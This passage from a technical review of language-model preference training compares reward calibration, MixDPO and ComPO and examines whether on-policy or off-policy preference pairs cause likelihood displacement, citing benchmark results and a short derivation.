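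Their remedy, reward calibration, rescales the two pushes during training so that the ratio stays near $\|g^-\|/\|g^+\|$, the middle of the band on a logarithmic scale. In the example, it multiplies the upward push by $\sqrt3$ and divides the downward push by $\sqrt3$. The chosen response then rises at 0.87 and the rejected one falls at 2.60, so the margin grows half as fast as under DPO. To save time, the method measures the gradients only in the output layer and smooths them over many steps. With these shortcuts, a Mistral-7B run took 11.4 hours instead of 11.

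Calibration usually moved the likelihood curves in the intended direction, but its effect on test scores varied widely. It raised DPO-trained Mistral-7B's average over six benchmarks from 24.3 to 36.4, mostly by repairing a failed run. The uncalibrated model scored 22.7% on ARC, about the same as guessing, compared with 60.9% for the calibrated model. But the uncalibrated model still solved 37.6% of the GSM8K problems, almost as many as the calibrated one, so it is not clear that displacement caused the failure. For Qwen2.5-7B, where DPO had worked normally, calibration added 0.5 points, and across seven losses the changes ranged from −0.05 to +1.33.

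The band describes one pair at one moment. In a real run, updates from other pairs also change the chosen response's probability, and the optimiser takes larger steps than the theory assumes. The condition also leaves out unseen responses, so two policies could follow identical paths inside the band while the rejected response's probability moves to entirely different responses.

### Dropping or keeping similar pairs

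Filtering with CHES scores protected refusals, and results on ordinary requests give another reason to drop some pairs. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues divided UltraFeedback into three groups by the difference between the two responses' quality ratings, then trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. The model learned faster and had a higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2 when the difference was larger, so pairs with nearly equal ratings were the least useful for training.

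They nevertheless argue for keeping such pairs and training on them with a different loss. Their method, MixDPO (unrelated to the mixed-logit method of the same name), first applies DPO to the pairs whose ratings differ by at least 0.5, then ordinary supervised training to the chosen responses of the remaining 7,387 pairs, about an eighth of the dataset. They report consistent improvements over DPO on three benchmarks with AI judges, especially in win rates that correct for answer length.

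MixDPO's result is limited support for keeping similar pairs, because its supervised loss ignores the rejected response and trains only on a well-rated text. The result shows that this text was worth learning from, which hardly conflicts with the case for dropping the pair from DPO. MixDPO also identifies similar pairs by their near-equal quality ratings, which are a poor guide to the embedding similarity that CHES measures.

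ComPO, the method in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, does try to use the comparison itself. It first trains with DPO on "clean" pairs and sets aside the "noisy" ones, whose log-probabilities under the reference model differ by at most 3. For the noisy pairs it never computes the gradient of a preference loss. Each step works as follows:

1. It makes 1,600 or more small random changes to the weights of the output layer.
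2. For each change, it checks whether the chosen responses in a small batch become more likely on average and the rejected ones less likely.
3. It adds up the changes that passed this test, subtracts those that failed, and removes the smallest entries.
4. It moves the weights in the resulting direction if more than 20% of the changes passed, and skips the batch otherwise.

The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length.

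| Starting model | DPO on all pairs | DPO on clean pairs | Clean pairs, then ComPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 9.71 | 9.41 | 11.66 |
| Mistral-7B, instruct | 24.14 | 23.89 | 26.17 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 4.14 | 4.28 | 5.39 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruct | 32.59 | 32.92 | 35.79 |

Dropping the noisy pairs made almost no difference, and adding ComPO raised scores by 1 to 3 points. Results on other tests were less consistent. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests, the instruct version of Mistral fell from 14.4 under DPO to 10.5 with ComPO added.

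As a side effect, the 20% rule also acts as a filter, because ComPO tends to skip the batches in which the chosen and rejected gradients are most alike. For very small random changes, the fraction that raises one log-probability and lowers another equals the angle between their gradients divided by 360 degrees. The fraction is 25% when the gradients are at right angles and zero when they are identical. The 20% threshold corresponds to an angle of 72 degrees, or a cosine of about 0.31.

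ComPO makes only tiny changes to the probabilities. In one test on a single pair with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the largest movements in six trials were a gain of 0.033 log units for the chosen response and a loss of 0.115 for the rejected one. DPO commonly moves both by tens of units. ComPO also changes only the output layer, so the hidden embeddings stay fixed. Under that condition, Razin and colleagues' theory rules out displacement for a single pair of one-token responses. ComPO's success fits their account, but it doesn't show that similar pairs are safe when training changes the whole network.

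### Pairs from the model and pairs from elsewhere

Developers can sample both responses from the model they are training or take them from other models or people. The squeezing and similarity accounts lead to opposite expectations about which source is safer.

*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) compared the two sources on 2,000 UltraFeedback prompts and found that every starting model gave higher probabilities to its own responses than to responses from elsewhere. Downward pushes on likely responses cause little squeezing, so on-policy pairs should lead to less displacement. But a model's answers to the same prompt also tend to resemble each other, which makes displacement worse according to the similarity account. The spillover to similar responses in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* may also do harm when those responses belong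 to other pairs.

The refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues comes closest to a controlled comparison. Its chosen responses became less likely in the pairs the models had written themselves but more likely in the "gold" pairs, which favours the similarity account. However, the source was not the only difference, because the gold pairs also had human labels and may have contained more contrasts between refusing and complying. Tajwar and colleagues recommended on-policy data in 2024, but their comparison of two language models did not isolate the source of the pairs.

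Results from mathematics are similarly divided. Training on mostly on-policy pairs did not prevent displacement under DPO, but when Zhu and colleagues penalised only the model's own wrong solutions, the distribution stayed spread out, as the squeezing account predicts. Both accounts could be right about different things, since on-policy pairs may keep the distribution from collapsing onto its most likely response while still lowering the probability of the chosen response along with that of the rejected one.

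Any comparison of the two sources also has to allow for a piece of arithmetic. Suppose both responses in each pair are fresh samples from the reference model. Their log-ratios then average $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$, whichever of them the labeller prefers. Since the chosen response lies half the margin above this average,

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta^+] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[m]}{2} - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

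If the average margin is 30 and the divergence is 20, the chosen responses lose 5 log units on average and the rejected ones lose 35. The chosen responses can gain on average only if half the margin exceeds the divergence. No such rule applies to responses from other sources. A fair test would therefore be to train two copies of a model on pairs from different sources, with the same prompts and the same judge, and then measure both on the same set of responses.

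Where the probability goes may depend more on whether developers keep drawing new pairs. A single batch of samples from the reference model, like any other fixed dataset, can't show which responses gain probability later in training. Repeatedly sampling from the model as it trains, as in the older reinforcement learning procedure, checks this directly, which none of the altered losses does.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect on-policy sampling to help. With enough samples per round, each update brings the policy into a region around the target where its new samples cover the target better, which reduces the error in the next round. A learner that samples only from the original model cannot match this, and the paper proves a lower bound on the data it needs. The theorem is about how fast the policy approaches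 its target and does not directly address displacement.

Further rounds with fresh pairs raised accuracy in Pang, Yuan and colleagues' mathematics experiment. But the loss included the likelihood term throughout, so the result does not show how much of the gain came from new samples and how much from additional training.
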